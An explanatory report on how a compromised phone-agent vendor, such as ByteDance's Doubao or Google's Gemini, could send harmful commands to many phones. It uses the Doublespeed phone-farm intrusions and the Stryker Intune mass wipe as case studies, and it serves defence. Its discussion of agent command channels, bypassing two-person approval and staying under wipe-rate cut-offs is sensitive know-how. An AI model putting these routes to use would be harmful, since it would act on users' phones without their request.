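# The risk that one compromised vendor could control millions of agent-operated phones

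## How a phone agent works and what its vendor controls

A phone agent is software that reads a phone's screen and operates its apps to carry out a user's request. If a user asks for a taxi to the airport, the agent opens the ride-hailing app, enters the destination, picks a car and takes the order as far as the payment step, pressing the same buttons a person would. In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, put such an agent on a ZTE phone as part of its Doubao assistant. In early 2026, Google added task automation to its Gemini assistant on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and Google's Pixel 10.

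The vendor of a phone agent is the company that runs its cloud service, model and updates. It may also make the phone, as Google does with the Pixel, or leave that to another firm, as ByteDance does. The vendor serves all its users from the same systems, so a break-in or serious mistake in those systems could in principle make a great many phones take unwanted actions at once. How much harm that could do depends on what the phones rely on the vendor for, most of which can be seen when an agent orders a taxi.

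### One request through the loop

Google's *Android Computer Control* is the developer guide to the framework on which Gemini's automation runs. To start a task, the assistant requests a session and names up to six apps it wants to operate, which it later works through one after another. Android opens a session only for an assistant that the phone's maker has preloaded and that holds a special permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, and it runs only one session at a time. The first time the assistant wants to operate an app, Android shows a dialog asking the user to agree or refuse.

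Android then starts the ride-hailing app on a virtual display, a second screen that stays hidden unless the user asks to see it. The assistant takes a screenshot, and a model uses it and the user's request to choose one action, such as tapping the destination field. The assistant performs the tap as a simulated touch, the app responds, and the assistant takes another screenshot. This loop repeats as the model chooses to type "airport", tap the right terminal, and tap the cheaper car. Near the end, the assistant can hand control back to the user, and Google does not let Gemini press the final button to order or pay, according to Android Authority's *Google Gemini’s task automation is finally live on the Galaxy S26*.

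Each round of the loop starts from whatever is on the screen, so nobody has to program the steps in advance, and the app's maker does not have to change any code. The agent can also handle unexpected screens. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, describes asking Gemini to order from a restaurant through Zomato, an Indian delivery app. Gemini got out of a dark-mode settings screen that was in the way, searched for the restaurant, found the dish, chose the portion size, added the dish and a free dessert to the cart, and stopped for payment.

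Agents are less reliable on long tasks than on short ones such as ordering a taxi, which takes perhaps a dozen steps. DoNews' *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026), a column on the launch of the second Doubao phone, reports a success rate above 80% on tasks the manufacturer selected. It also cites a Chinese state research institute's figure of 18% for agents in general on tasks of 500 steps or more.

The app on the virtual display uses what is already on the phone, including the user's logged-in account, saved addresses and usually a stored card. The taxi company therefore sees an order from its customer's own phone. *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) recounts that Chinese banks likewise could not tell the agent's actions from the user's on the first Doubao phone. Some apps could still refuse to work while the agent was present. *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's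 New AI Agent* (Lv, Li and Zheng) reports that WeChat logged users out over an "abnormality in the login environment" and that two banks' apps told customers to disable the agent first.

The phone has to capture the screen and perform the tap, but the action can be chosen either on the phone or in the vendor's cloud, and vendors have published little about which they use. Google does not state in its guide where the model runs. According to Infobae's *Google prepara la llegada de Gemini Intelligence a Android* (2026), much of the processing takes place on the device, but that describes Gemini Intelligence as a whole, and task automation is only one of its features. Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks* gives limits of about five requests a day for free users and up to 120 for the top subscription tier. This weakly suggests that the model runs in the cloud, since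 a company has more reason to ration work done on its own computers than on its customers' phones.

The signs of cloud processing are stronger with Doubao. In a statement that Lv and colleagues quote, ByteDance's team promised not to store screen content in the cloud for training, but that doesn't rule out sending it there for processing. Sacks describes a user's video in which a bank balance from the Doubao phone also appeared on other devices logged into the same Doubao account, which is hard to explain if nothing left the phone.

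When the model runs in the cloud, the phone repeatedly uploads a screenshot, receives an action the model has chosen, and performs it. Android checks which assistant is making the request and which apps it may operate, but Google's guide describes no step at which the phone compares a particular tap with what the user asked for. If the model ran on the phone, the vendor could no longer dictate each tap as it happens, though it would still supply the model.

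### Where the agent gets its power

Android normally prevents apps from seeing or interacting with each other. PocketMagic's tutorial *Programmatically Injecting Events on Android* shows that simulated taps work inside the programmer's own app but crash it when it sends them to another app. An agent needs some exception to this rule to operate other apps.

The accessibility service is the exception that the widest range of software can use. Android's designers meant it for disabled users, and it lets an app read the screen and tap in other apps. A vendor that relies on it needs no special arrangement with the phone's maker. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, examined six phones with agents on them, and Sacks summarises the results. The agents enabled accessibility permissions and could then see bank card passwords and chat logs, and click, long-press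 and swipe, without notifying the user. Some phones turned the service off after the task, but others left it on after enabling it to hail a ride through the Didi app.

ByteDance's Doubao assistant had deeper system access on the company's first phone, the nubia M153. ZTE, which owns the nubia brand, gave the assistant INJECT_EVENTS, a permission to create touches and key presses in other apps. The source code around Jimmy's *Add INJECT_KEY_EVENTS permission* shows that Android marks this permission "signature", so only software signed with the same key as the phone's own system can receive it. One technician told Lv and colleagues that the assistant was in effect part of the operating system.

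Android uses separate permissions for creating input and reading the display. Its documentation therefore does not support a claim that the same article repeats and that has since become common, that INJECT_EVENTS lets the assistant read the screen as well as tap on it. The code change by Jimmy adds a closely related permission and describes only key presses, which "may be delivered to ANY window"; it does not mention reading the window's contents. Android Open Source Project's *Restricted screen reading* lists three other permissions for reading the screen: READ_FRAME_BUFFER, CAPTURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT and CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT. Up to Android 9, a phone maker could give these to its privileged preloaded apps, which could then capture the screen silently. Since Android 10, an app needs either the system's signature or the user's consent.

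The e Foundation develops its own version of Android, and its copy of the Android code likewise describes READ_FRAME_BUFFER as the permission for taking screenshots and rules out its use by third-party apps. Google has since slightly widened access. *Add role protection level to READ_FRAME_BUFFER* (Nair, 2025), a change by a Google engineer, extends the permission to a system role called "vendor intelligence" so that services in that role can capture screenshots.

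So the technicians were probably right about what the Doubao assistant can do but wrong about why it can do it. It plainly reads the screen, but it must use something other than INJECT_EVENTS to do so, and the press reports do not establish what. Software that can only read the screen may steal a password but cannot itself spend the money, while software that can only tap has no view of what it is tapping. A phone maker that gives one outside company both abilities has made two separate decisions and could reverse either one alone.

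Google's Computer Control lets an assistant see and touch apps in a single session, but only on a virtual display. Android Authority found in the framework's code that each session has its own display and virtual input devices. The assistant can ask for the display to stay active while the phone is locked, provided that someone unlocked the phone to start the session. A task can therefore run while the phone is in a pocket, with a notification as the only outward sign. Google says Gemini cannot see other apps' content during the session, according to Android Authority's *Gemini on Galaxy S26 and Pixel 10 can finally control other apps*. This is an improvement on the accessibility service, which exposes everything.

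An app's maker can offer functions for the agent to call, so the agent doesn't need screenshots. Google's system for this is AppFunctions. Google's *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* (McCullough, 2026) describes a private test with the Korean messenger KakaoTalk, which offers agents functions for sending a message and starting a voice call. A taxi app might offer a function for booking a ride, and the agent would then supply the destination instead of making a dozen taps. According to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, the app's maker decides which functions to offer, whereas under Computer Control the preloaded assistant is in charge.

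The same page also recommends an option in which the agent communicates directly with the app maker's servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. If the agent's model also runs in the cloud, a taxi order could go from the vendor's servers to the taxi company's without passing through the phone, so a safety check on the phone would not detect it.

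### Control routes and fleets

The vendor has three control routes, or ways to change what phones do. It can send live commands, choosing the next tap in the cloud while a task is running. It can change the model or its configuration, which alters how the agent behaves from the next request onward. It can also issue software updates that replace the agent on the phone, including any checks the agent contains. The vendor marks these updates as its own with a secret number called a signing key.

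Configuration can carry a good deal of authority, though it sounds the most harmless of these. Google's servers send phones a list of the apps that Gemini may operate, with each app's name paired with its maker's signing certificate to exclude impostors. Siddiqui counted 106 apps on 10 November 2026 and 114 two days later, on a newer release of Android. Google changes the list on its servers, but the user still has to agree before Gemini first operates a newly listed app. Phones receive the list even if they cannot use it. Siddiqui found it on two older Pixels that do not support task automation.

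Different companies can control different routes into the same phone. Google runs the assistant and signs the operating system on a Pixel, but on a Galaxy, Google runs the assistant and Samsung signs the system. The division is less clear on the Doubao phone. Android grants the INJECT_EVENTS permission only to software with the system's signature. If ZTE followed that rule, it must have signed at least the component that does the tapping, whatever ByteDance controls from its cloud.

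A vendor's fleet is all the phones its agent can act on. A fleet compromise is a single intrusion, theft or error at the vendor that lets harmful actions run on many of those phones. A bad configuration that sends wrong orders from a hundred thousand accounts would qualify, even without an attacker.

This differs from hijacking a single phone, which is an old problem. MITRE's *Input Injection*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists malware that already taps and swipes on victims' phones. SharkBot uses the accessibility service to simulate touches and get around multi-factor login. TrickMo clicks through pop-ups before the user has time to react. The result may look much like an agent at work, but the criminals have to get their malware onto each phone separately. Hostile text on a web page or in a message can mislead an agent that reads it, but it also mainly endangers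 the phone that displays it.

The victims of a fleet compromise have only the vendor in common. They need not have installed malicious software or opened a malicious message. The software on their phones is genuine and follows the vendor's instructions, as its makers intended, so a malware scan would find nothing.

### How large the fleets are

ByteDance's fleet would total about 230,000 phones if ZTE sold every phone in the two reported batches. DoNews gives a limit of 30,000 units for the first Doubao phone, a preview model for developers and enthusiasts that cost 3,499 yuan (about $495). Its successor, the nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026 from 5,999 yuan, with a reported stock of around 200,000. More than 370,000 people had reserved one on the shopping site JD.com alone, but DoNews treats the eventual sales as an open question.

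The number of phones on which the agent can do much is probably lower. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) and the Chinese newspaper Global Times describe the phone-operating function as a beta. Under the consent rules that came with the second phone, few outside apps had agreed to let the agent operate them at launch. The ride-hailing service Caocao had, so the taxi order would work. The agent still could not operate WeChat, Taobao or Alipay.

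Google's fleet is harder to estimate and almost certainly larger. Task automation began in March 2026 with six apps, in the United States and South Korea, first on the Galaxy S26 and then on the Pixel 10. In July, Google spoke of more than 40 apps. In November, it extended the feature to Britain, India and Japan, and *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026) announced the wider suite for more phones. *Gemini Intelligence anche su Pixel 10 e motorola signature 27* (Punto Informatico) lists the phones then covered as the Pixel 11, the Pixel 10 series except the 10a, the Galaxy S26, three Samsung folding phones and the Motorola Signature 27. *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels* (Kumari) notes that Google planned to release the features over several weeks and that availability would vary by device and region.

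None of these accounts includes a count of the phones on which users have turned on app automation, and there appears to be no published figure. The claim that Google's fleet runs to "millions" is an inference from phone sales. It is reasonable, since Samsung and Google sell millions of flagship phones, but a phone joins the fleet only when its owner turns the feature on. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 million eligible phones were in use. If one owner in ten had turned the feature on, the fleet would be 2 million phones. If one in a hundred had, it would be 200,000, about the stock of the second Doubao phone.

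Forecasts for "AI phones" don't show how many phones an agent can operate. DoNews cites a forecast from the market researcher Counterpoint that phones supporting generative AI will make up 45% of world shipments in 2026, but most of the features that label covers, such as editing photos and summarising text, don't let anyone press buttons in other apps.

A vendor can also add automation to phones people already own, so its fleet can grow much faster than new phones sell. The Pixel 10 went on sale in 2025, so many people already owned one when Gemini's automation reached it in March 2026.

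## Live commands from the vendor's cloud

An intruder can act on many phones at once most easily when the agent's model runs in the cloud. The phones already accept taps from the vendor's servers, so an intruder who controls the right server doesn't have to get malware onto anyone's phone or steal the signing key needed for a fake software update.

Encryption does little to protect phones against a fleet compromise. It stops outsiders from reading or changing the traffic between the phone and the vendor, and it lets the phone confirm that it has reached the vendor's real server. But the harmful commands come from that real server, over the same connection as the genuine ones.

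### What a phone sends and what comes back

The most detailed description of this traffic is of the first Doubao phone. Lao Dai (老戴), a creator on the Chinese video site Bilibili, analysed the phone's assistant in a video, and Sohu Tech Products' *Inside the AI Phone* summarises the findings. During a task, the phone sent an image of about 250 KB to a ByteDance server every three to five seconds. The server returned a command of about 1 KB naming one of seven kinds of action, such as opening an app, clicking, typing or swiping.

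At that rate, a taxi order of a dozen steps would take between 36 seconds and a minute. The phone would upload about 3 MB of images and receive about 12 KB of commands. If the second Doubao phone works the same way, sending one command to all of the roughly 230,000 phones in both batches would take about 230 MB. A data centre can easily send that much, so the volume of traffic would not slow an intruder down.

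A server that can only choose among seven actions can't use this channel to run its own program on the phone. But people do nearly everything on their phones by opening apps, tapping, typing and swiping, so this limit rules out little that a thief would want to do.

INJECT_EVENTS does not let the Doubao assistant read the screen. The analysis suggests that a component called autoaction does this by taking finished images straight from the graphics processor's memory. It works on a virtual screen with the same resolution as the real one, so the user can keep using the phone. Sohu Tech Products warns that this method may also capture screens that banking apps protect against screenshots. Those images would then go to the cloud with the rest.

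Another component, aikernel, used up to 160 MB of memory, which the analysis takes as a sign that some AI processing happens on the phone. At four bits per parameter, 160 MB would hold a model of about 320 million parameters. That is small for a model that has to navigate unfamiliar apps, although the figure may not count all the memory the phone uses for a model. The small size fits the article's conclusion that most of the reasoning happens in the cloud.

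The article condenses the video and doesn't explain how Lao Dai took the measurements. Anyone who runs a Wi-Fi network can see how much data a phone sends and when, so the sizes and timings are easy to obtain. To count the kinds of command, Lao Dai would probably have had to decrypt the traffic or read the assistant's code. The figures describe one preview model from late 2025, and Google's traffic may look quite different.

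The analysis covers tasks already under way and leaves open whether the cloud can start one on an idle phone. The answer greatly affects how many phones an intruder could reach at once. Suppose 200,000 owners each start five two-minute tasks a day. If the cloud can only steer tasks that users have started, an intruder could act on about 1,400 phones at any given moment and would have to stay in the system for a day to reach all 200,000. If the cloud can start tasks itself, the intruder could immediately reach every phone that is switched on and connected.

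### The dispute over uploading screens

Ma Huateng, the chairman of WeChat's owner Tencent, publicly objected to the Doubao phone's reliance on the cloud. He called sending phone screens there "extremely unsafe and irresponsible", according to *AI權限爭議後 豆包新款手機下季亮相*, an early 2026 article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. The Doubao team replied that it would do only what users had authorised and that its cloud processing followed a principle of "no storage, no training".

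This goes further than ByteDance's earlier promise not to store screen content for training. If the company keeps its word, an intruder will not find old screens on its servers, but could still read new ones as they arrive, because the model has to see an image before it can choose a tap. A promise about images also doesn't cover the commands sent back to the phone. The point about authorisation doesn't help much either, since an intruder would be using permissions the user had already given the genuine assistant.

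Ma's objection also addresses only the data that leaves the phone, not the commands that reach it. If the phone uploaded a brief text description instead of a full image, it would reveal less about its owner, but it would be just as likely to carry out a harmful command.

Tencent also had a commercial reason to object. World Journal reports that Tencent's WeChat, the delivery company Meituan and Alibaba restricted the assistant within a day or so of its launch because it was accessing the traffic and data their businesses depend on. That is a reason to be wary of Tencent's motives, but it doesn't make Ma wrong about the risk.

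ByteDance has since sought to put its assistant on more companies' phones. According to World Journal, it supplies OPPO and vivo with separate components, such as access to its AI models, and offers smaller makers such as Transsion and Meizu a built-in Doubao assistant for licence and subscription fees. Ren Ju, the founder of a company that makes phone agents, told Chinese media that the first Doubao phone was easy to block partly because it was a single model with few users. Software spread across many makers' phones would be harder for apps to block. It isn't clear whether these other versions will be able to operate apps. If they can, and they all take commands from ByteDance's servers, a single intrusion could affect several brands of phone.

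### The parts of the backend

A vendor's backend consists of the servers and internal tools behind the agent, and an intruder may control only part of it. ByteDance and Google have published little about how theirs are designed. Such a service needs at least a way to sign users in and track their sessions, a queue of tasks, servers that run the model, and a console for staff. In a small company, one program may do several of these jobs.

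The sign-in and session service links each phone to an account and determines which messages go to which phone. An intruder who controlled it could send requests to the rest of the backend as any user. But the service doesn't choose what to tap on the phone, so the intruder would need the genuine model to carry out the false request, and the model might refuse an obviously harmful one. The user's logins to banks and shops would stay on the phone, where the intruder couldn't reach them directly.

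The phone could check that its user had made the request. It might keep a record of what the user typed or said to the assistant and reject any session that did not match an entry. The phone would have to make this check itself, because an intruder who controls a server can turn off any check that runs there.

The task queue holds requests until a model server is free. It may also hold them until a set time, for example if the user has asked for groceries every Friday. An intruder with access to the queue could add the same task for thousands of phones, or change the delivery address in waiting tasks. This gives the intruder less precise control than choosing each tap, because they would not see the screens and could not respond if an app displayed something unexpected. Staff would also have some time to notice and delete the tasks while they were in the queue.

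To detect a changed task, the phone could use its own secret key to compute a short code from each request when the user makes it. Before starting the task, the phone would compute the code again, and any change to the request, such as a different address, would produce a different code. This would protect the wording of the request, but the phone still couldn't check whether the taps that followed served that request.

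An intruder who controlled the model servers would have more power, because those servers receive every screenshot and choose every tap. The intruder would not have to get a false request past the model, and could adapt to whatever the app displayed. But the servers alone would not let the intruder unlock a phone, supply a fingerprint when an app requires one, or replace the phone's software. If the phone accepts only tasks that its user has started, the intruder would also lose control when the task ended. An intruder who altered the model itself could do more lasting damage.

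The phone can check that a command is a permitted action and that it applies to an app the session covers, as Android does when it limits a Gemini session to the apps named at the start. A tap that changed the destination in the taxi app would pass both checks. Google's rule against Gemini pressing the final button will survive an intrusion into the cloud if software on the phone blocks the tap, but an intruder who is choosing the taps can ignore the rule if it is only an instruction to the model. Remote attestation, which gives the phone cryptographic evidence of the software a server is running, could reveal that someone had replaced the software on a model server, but it would not reveal a false task in the queue.

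Staff use a console to investigate faults, suspend accounts and test new features. An intruder who gets into it can use any of its functions. If it can start tasks on any phone, the intruder gains most of the powers of the other parts without breaking into each one. A console that only displays error rates would be of little use to an intruder. The misuse may also look like an employee's normal work, as when attackers wiped devices at the medical-technology company Stryker through its own management software. The console should not give access to the signing keys, which a vendor can keep on separate equipment.

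A phone is unlikely to recognise that a command from the console was sent by an intruder, because the command arrives through the normal session. The phone can still enforce rules that apply whoever sent the command, such as asking the user before any payment.

### The two intrusions at Doublespeed

Hackers have twice broken into the backend of Doublespeed, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2025 that uses fake, AI-generated influencers to promote its customers' products on TikTok. Doublespeed runs the influencers' accounts from racks of real phones so that TikTok will take them for ordinary users. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* describes a service that lets clients direct thousands of accounts.

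Doublespeed received $1 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z. The firm's profile of the company, a16z Speedrun's *Doublespeed*, lists four employees and advertises that one person can now do the work of a 30-person team. A hacker later reported that Doublespeed had about 1,100 phones, which would be about 275 per employee.

The hacker told 404 Media that he had found a flaw in Doublespeed's systems and reported it to the company on 31 October 2025. When the site published his account in mid-December, he said he still had access. Doublespeed did not respond to the site's request for comment and has not publicly explained what it did with the warning.

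Slashdot's *Doublespeed Hack Reveals What Its AI-Generated Accounts Are Promoting* quotes the hacker, who said he could see the phones in use, the PCs that controlled them, the TikTok accounts assigned to them and the tasks waiting to run. He also had the passwords for the company's proxies, which are servers that relay a phone's internet traffic, and links for controlling the phones attached to each PC. Wilkins points out in *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated “Influencers” on Instagram* that this was the whole backend for managing the phones, well beyond a single account. The flaw had apparently exposed a staff console, a task queue and a channel for live commands.

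The hacker demonstrated control of one phone's camera, though 404 Media wrote that the hack allowed him to take control of more than 1,000 phones, and later accounts such as IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans* repeat this. According to the full 404 Media article, which worldecology.info (2026) reprints, he took over the camera to prove his access, and the picture seemed to show the phone in a rack with others. He also supplied a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts, and 404 Media found about 200 of them promoting products.

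The evidence shows that he could command at least one phone and had obtained the company's data. Judging by the control links, he could probably have operated the other phones too, but he did not test this. He thought he could have used the TikTok accounts "by puppeting the phones or adding tasks", and said he had tried neither.

A hacker did try adding tasks a few months later. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reports that someone got into a backend system and tried to make Doublespeed's accounts post memes calling a16z the "antichrist". *Inside the AI Phone Farm, What the Doublespeed Hack Exposed*, an analysis by the security company Penligent, dates the report to April 2026. 404 Media had seen screenshots, and according to AI-Radar's *Attack on Doublespeed*, they showed the meme in customers' dashboards, waiting to be published.

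AI-Radar also relays the hacker's larger claims to have stolen 47 MB of data, gained the ability to post from 573 accounts, and "dumped" 413 phones. Hackers usually use "dump" to mean copying data from something, so the last claim may refer only to records about the phones. It doesn't establish that the hacker could operate them.

Zuhair Lakhani, one of Doublespeed's founders, confirmed the unauthorised access. He said it involved an older system for queuing posts, which the company had kept because some customers still relied on it. He said the company had since secured the system, no unauthorised posts had gone out, and there was no evidence of a wider effect on customers.

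Neither Lakhani's statement nor the hacker's claims explain why the memes never appeared. Staff may have deleted them in time, in which case the delay in the queue worked as a defence. Or the old system may have lost the ability to publish, in which case Doublespeed was lucky. Either way, the company had left an old route into its service open for existing customers' convenience. The vendor of a phone agent will face the same temptation whenever older phones depend on a server it would otherwise retire.

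The published reports don't identify the flaw behind either intrusion. Penligent lists weaknesses that a backend of this kind might have, including staff logins without a second factor, a server that doesn't check whether senders are authorized to issue commands, and forgotten test copies of the console. Penligent based the list on Doublespeed's advertising and general experience, so the list isn't evidence of how the hackers got in. But Penligent is right that these are all ordinary mistakes in web software, which an intruder could exploit without knowing anything about AI models.

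The intrusions do not seem to have hurt the business much. In July, Dellinger (2026) described Doublespeed in *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism* as an operating business whose founder was happy to play up its dystopian image to get attention.

### Company phones and private phones

Doublespeed owned the phones it operated and had set them up to carry out commands from its backend, so its software didn't need anyone else's consent. On a private phone, Android may require the user's approval before an assistant first operates an app, and a bank's app may require a fingerprint before it sends money. A hacker who got into Google's backend might therefore find it harder to make phones take harmful actions than the hackers who got into Doublespeed's would have.

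The possible harm is much greater on private phones. Doublespeed's phones held the accounts of invented people, and the first hacker's ideas for misusing them were spam and free computing power. A private phone holds its owner's messages and photographs, and often gives access to their savings. The owner might notice misuse, such as a taxi they didn't order, while nobody may be watching a phone in a rack. But the owner sees less of what an agent does if it works on a hidden display.

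Doublespeed could also have cut off its phones by unplugging them at the racks. The vendor of a phone agent can't do this with its users' phones, but it could stop the live commands by shutting down its own servers, provided that its staff still control those servers and realise that something is wrong.

The two intrusions are weak evidence of how likely a break-in is at a large vendor. Google and ByteDance can afford far more security staff than a start-up with four employees, but they are also far more attractive targets.

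## Remote-management tools turned against the devices they manage

Organisations use remote-management tools to configure, update, lock or wipe their devices from one console. Companies manage employees' laptops and phones this way, and schools manage pupils' tablets. Like a phone agent's backend, a management console gives a few people power over many devices. Attackers have had years to learn how to misuse these consoles, and have done so at organisations far larger than Doublespeed. In March 2026 they wiped tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, an American medical equipment maker with about 56,000 employees.

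### What the console can do

Stryker managed its devices with Intune, a cloud service from Microsoft. Once a device enrols in Intune, it accepts commands whenever it is online. Microsoft's list of commands for Windows computers includes restarting the machine, finding it on a map, changing its administrator password and opening a remote-control session. The "Retire" command removes the company's data but leaves personal files alone, while "Wipe" removes everything and restores the factory settings. An administrator can send a command to up to 100 devices at once, for example when a school clears its pupils' devices at the end of the year.

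Administrators can also change the software on a device. Perez (2026) points out in *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About* that an Intune administrator can run scripts with full system rights on every enrolled Windows computer and silently remove applications, including security software. Perez, who investigates break-ins for a living, finds that many companies still treat the job as routine support, and that the administrator often reads email and browses the web with the same account and laptop that could be used to erase every device in the company.

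Security software on the device has little chance of recognising a malicious wipe. The command comes from Microsoft's real servers, through management software that the company chose to install, and the device carries it out with its own reset function. An honest administrator sends the same command when someone loses a phone. The device has no way to check why the command was sent or whether an attacker has taken over the administrator's account. Someone watching the management console has a better chance, because they can see one account wiping thousands of devices in a night.

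### The attack on Stryker

*Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) relays the most detailed account of the attack, which an unnamed source gave to the security news site BleepingComputer. The attackers took over an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful kind of account in a company's Microsoft systems. Then, between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC on 11 March, they used Intune's wipe command to erase nearly 80,000 devices.

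How the Stryker attackers got their first account is not public. McCann (2026), in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*, reports that researchers suspected stolen credentials or a way to raise an ordinary account's privileges. Analysts also stressed that nobody had broken into Intune itself.

Employees' posts roughly support the source's times. Zetter Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* quotes one post that puts the attack at about 3:30 a.m. on the US east coast (7:30 UTC) and another that puts it at 12:30 a.m., close to the start of the three-hour period.

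Wiping 80,000 devices in three hours means wiping about 440 a minute. An attacker working by hand in batches of 100 would have had to submit a new batch every 13 or 14 seconds for three hours, so a script seems more likely. Perez notes that a program with the right permissions can send commands to an organisation's devices without anyone logging in to the console.

The attackers claimed a much larger number. On the day of the attack, Krebs on Security (2026) reported their claim to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and forced offices in 79 countries to close. The group, Handala, presents itself as activist, but the security company Palo Alto Networks links it to Iran's intelligence ministry.

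This claim is doubtful. Stryker's website lists employees in only 61 countries. Handala also said it had stolen 50 terabytes of data, but investigators found no evidence that any data left the company, according to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*. Handala's total of 200,000 devices would be about 3.6 per employee, although it includes servers. A total of 80,000 would be about 1.4 per employee, which is plausible for a company that issues laptops and manages phones. The lower figure is the better estimate, but it rests on one anonymous source.

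### Employees' own phones

The wipe also reached employees' own phones. Krebs on Security quotes an unnamed worker who told the *Irish Examiner* that "anyone with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had their devices wiped". According to Zetter Zero Day, an employee in Australia wrote on Reddit that they had lost all the personal data on enrolled devices. The employee could also no longer log in to many accounts, because the phone had supplied the second-factor codes. Stryker told employees to remove Intune and several other work apps from their own phones.

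The worker's remark about Outlook is probably too broad. Microsoft's list of devices that Intune can wipe includes iPhones, iPads and company-owned Android phones, but not an employee's own Android phone with a work profile (a separate compartment for the employer's apps and data). Microsoft's *Troubleshooting device actions in Intune* explains that Google does not let a management provider factory-reset these phones. The personal phones that were wiped were therefore probably iPhones, or Android phones enrolled in some other way, though the reports don't give their makes.

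If so, Android protected some employees from an intruder who held the most powerful account in the company. The intruder could change Stryker's settings in Intune but not Google's rule, because the phone's operating system enforces it. The operating system could limit a phone agent's vendor in the same way.

### What Stryker disclosed

Stryker disclosed the attack to investors on the day it happened, in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), before it knew how much harm had been done. The next day, Stryker told customers in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the attack had affected only its internal Microsoft systems and that the company had detected no malware. On 23 March it corrected the second point, saying investigators had found a malicious file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity, though the file could not spread.

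The wipe itself still seems to have involved no malware, as many headlines had by then reported, but the intruders do seem to have used malware beforehand. Security software therefore had at least some chance of detecting them while they prepared, even if it could do nothing about the wipe commands.

By 13 March, Stryker had said it believed the incident was contained. It has not said whether its staff interrupted the wiping or the attackers finished. Its medical products kept working, which the company attributed to their separation from its office systems. Some of its hospital software, for instance, runs in Amazon's and Google's clouds.

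Recovery took much longer than containment. Knobbe Martens' *Stryker Provides Update After Cyberattack* quotes a filing of 12 March in which Stryker reported disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping. Some patients who needed personalised implants had their operations postponed. The chief executive, Kevin Lobo, later told analysts that Stryker "couldn't make product for almost three weeks", according to MarketBeat. Healthcare Dive reports that sales grew by 2.6% in the first quarter, after growing by between 10% and nearly 12% in every quarter of 2025. Cybersecurity Dive describes a later filing in which Stryker called the effect on its first-quarter earnings material. Stryker kept its sales forecast for the year, so it expected to win back most of the lost business.

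### CISA's advice and the problem of the second approver

A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an alert that named Stryker and made three recommendations to organisations with management tools:

- Give each administrator only the permissions the job requires, and only over the devices and users it concerns.
- Require a form of multi-factor login that resists phishing, and control access to privileged accounts tightly.
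- Require a second administrator's approval for wipes, scripts, changes to administrators' roles and other high-impact actions.

Microsoft (2026) had published the same three measures four days earlier. Neither organisation said which of the measures Stryker had lacked. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) had recommended the third a year before the attack, but Perez writes that most of the organisations he assesses have not turned it on.

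Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains how the third measure works. An administrator who wants to wipe a device submits a request with a reason. Intune holds the request until a different administrator, from a designated group of approvers, approves it. The first administrator must then confirm the action. Nobody, not even a Global Administrator, can approve their own request.

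McMurry (2026), in *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed*, objects that the rule requires approval from a second account, not a second person. An intruder with a Global Administrator account can create another account, make it an approver and accept their own request within minutes. The attackers at Stryker reportedly did create a new account of this kind. McMurry's company sells security services, and he repeats Handala's figure of 200,000 devices as fact, but his objection doesn't depend on that figure.

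Microsoft's rules partly address McMurry's objection. An organisation can also require approval for changes to Intune roles and to the approval rules themselves, which makes it harder for an intruder to change them alone. But the approvers are the members of a security group, and Microsoft's list of protected changes does not clearly include adding someone to that group. A Global Administrator can normally edit such groups, so the objection probably still holds for an intruder with that role, although the intruder would need more steps and leave more traces.

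He proposes making that power harder to get. Nobody should be a Global Administrator permanently. Administrators would activate the role for a limited time when they needed it, and would have to sign in again with a physical security key. An intruder who had stolen only a login session could not activate it. Two-person approval inside a phone agent's vendor would need similar protection, or an intruder with one stolen account could again give both approvals.

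McMurry also proposes an automatic cut-off. If an account wipes five or more devices within fifteen minutes, the system would end that account's sessions and those of any account that had recently gained high privileges. At the rate reported from Stryker, the attackers wiped five devices in less than a second. If the cut-off had taken a minute to work, about 440 devices would have been lost instead of 80,000. This assumes that the cut-off also cancelled commands already waiting for delivery, which ending a login session may not do.

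An intruder who knew the limit could stay below it by wiping four devices every fifteen minutes. At that rate, one account would need about seven months to wipe 80,000 devices, which would give staff plenty of time to notice. However, a school that resets hundreds of tablets every summer would want an exception to the limit, and an intruder might be able to use that exception too.

### Three earlier cases

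In July 2021, the ransomware group REvil attacked businesses through VSA, a remote-management tool made by the American company Kaseya. Many of Kaseya's customers were firms that looked after other companies' computers. The attackers exploited unpatched flaws to get past the login on VSA servers that customers ran themselves. They used the tool's normal functions to send ransomware to the computers those servers managed. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group of volunteer security researchers, had reported the key flaw to Kaseya in April, but the company was still preparing the patch for customers' servers when REvil attacked.

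Kaseya put the damage at fewer than 60 direct customers and up to 1,500 businesses that relied on those customers. It did not publish a count of devices, and no independent party has confirmed REvil's claim of more than a million. The security company Sophos noted that Kaseya had told customers to exclude VSA's working folders from antivirus scans. The attackers put their ransomware in one of those folders, so antivirus software did not scan it where customers had set the exclusion.

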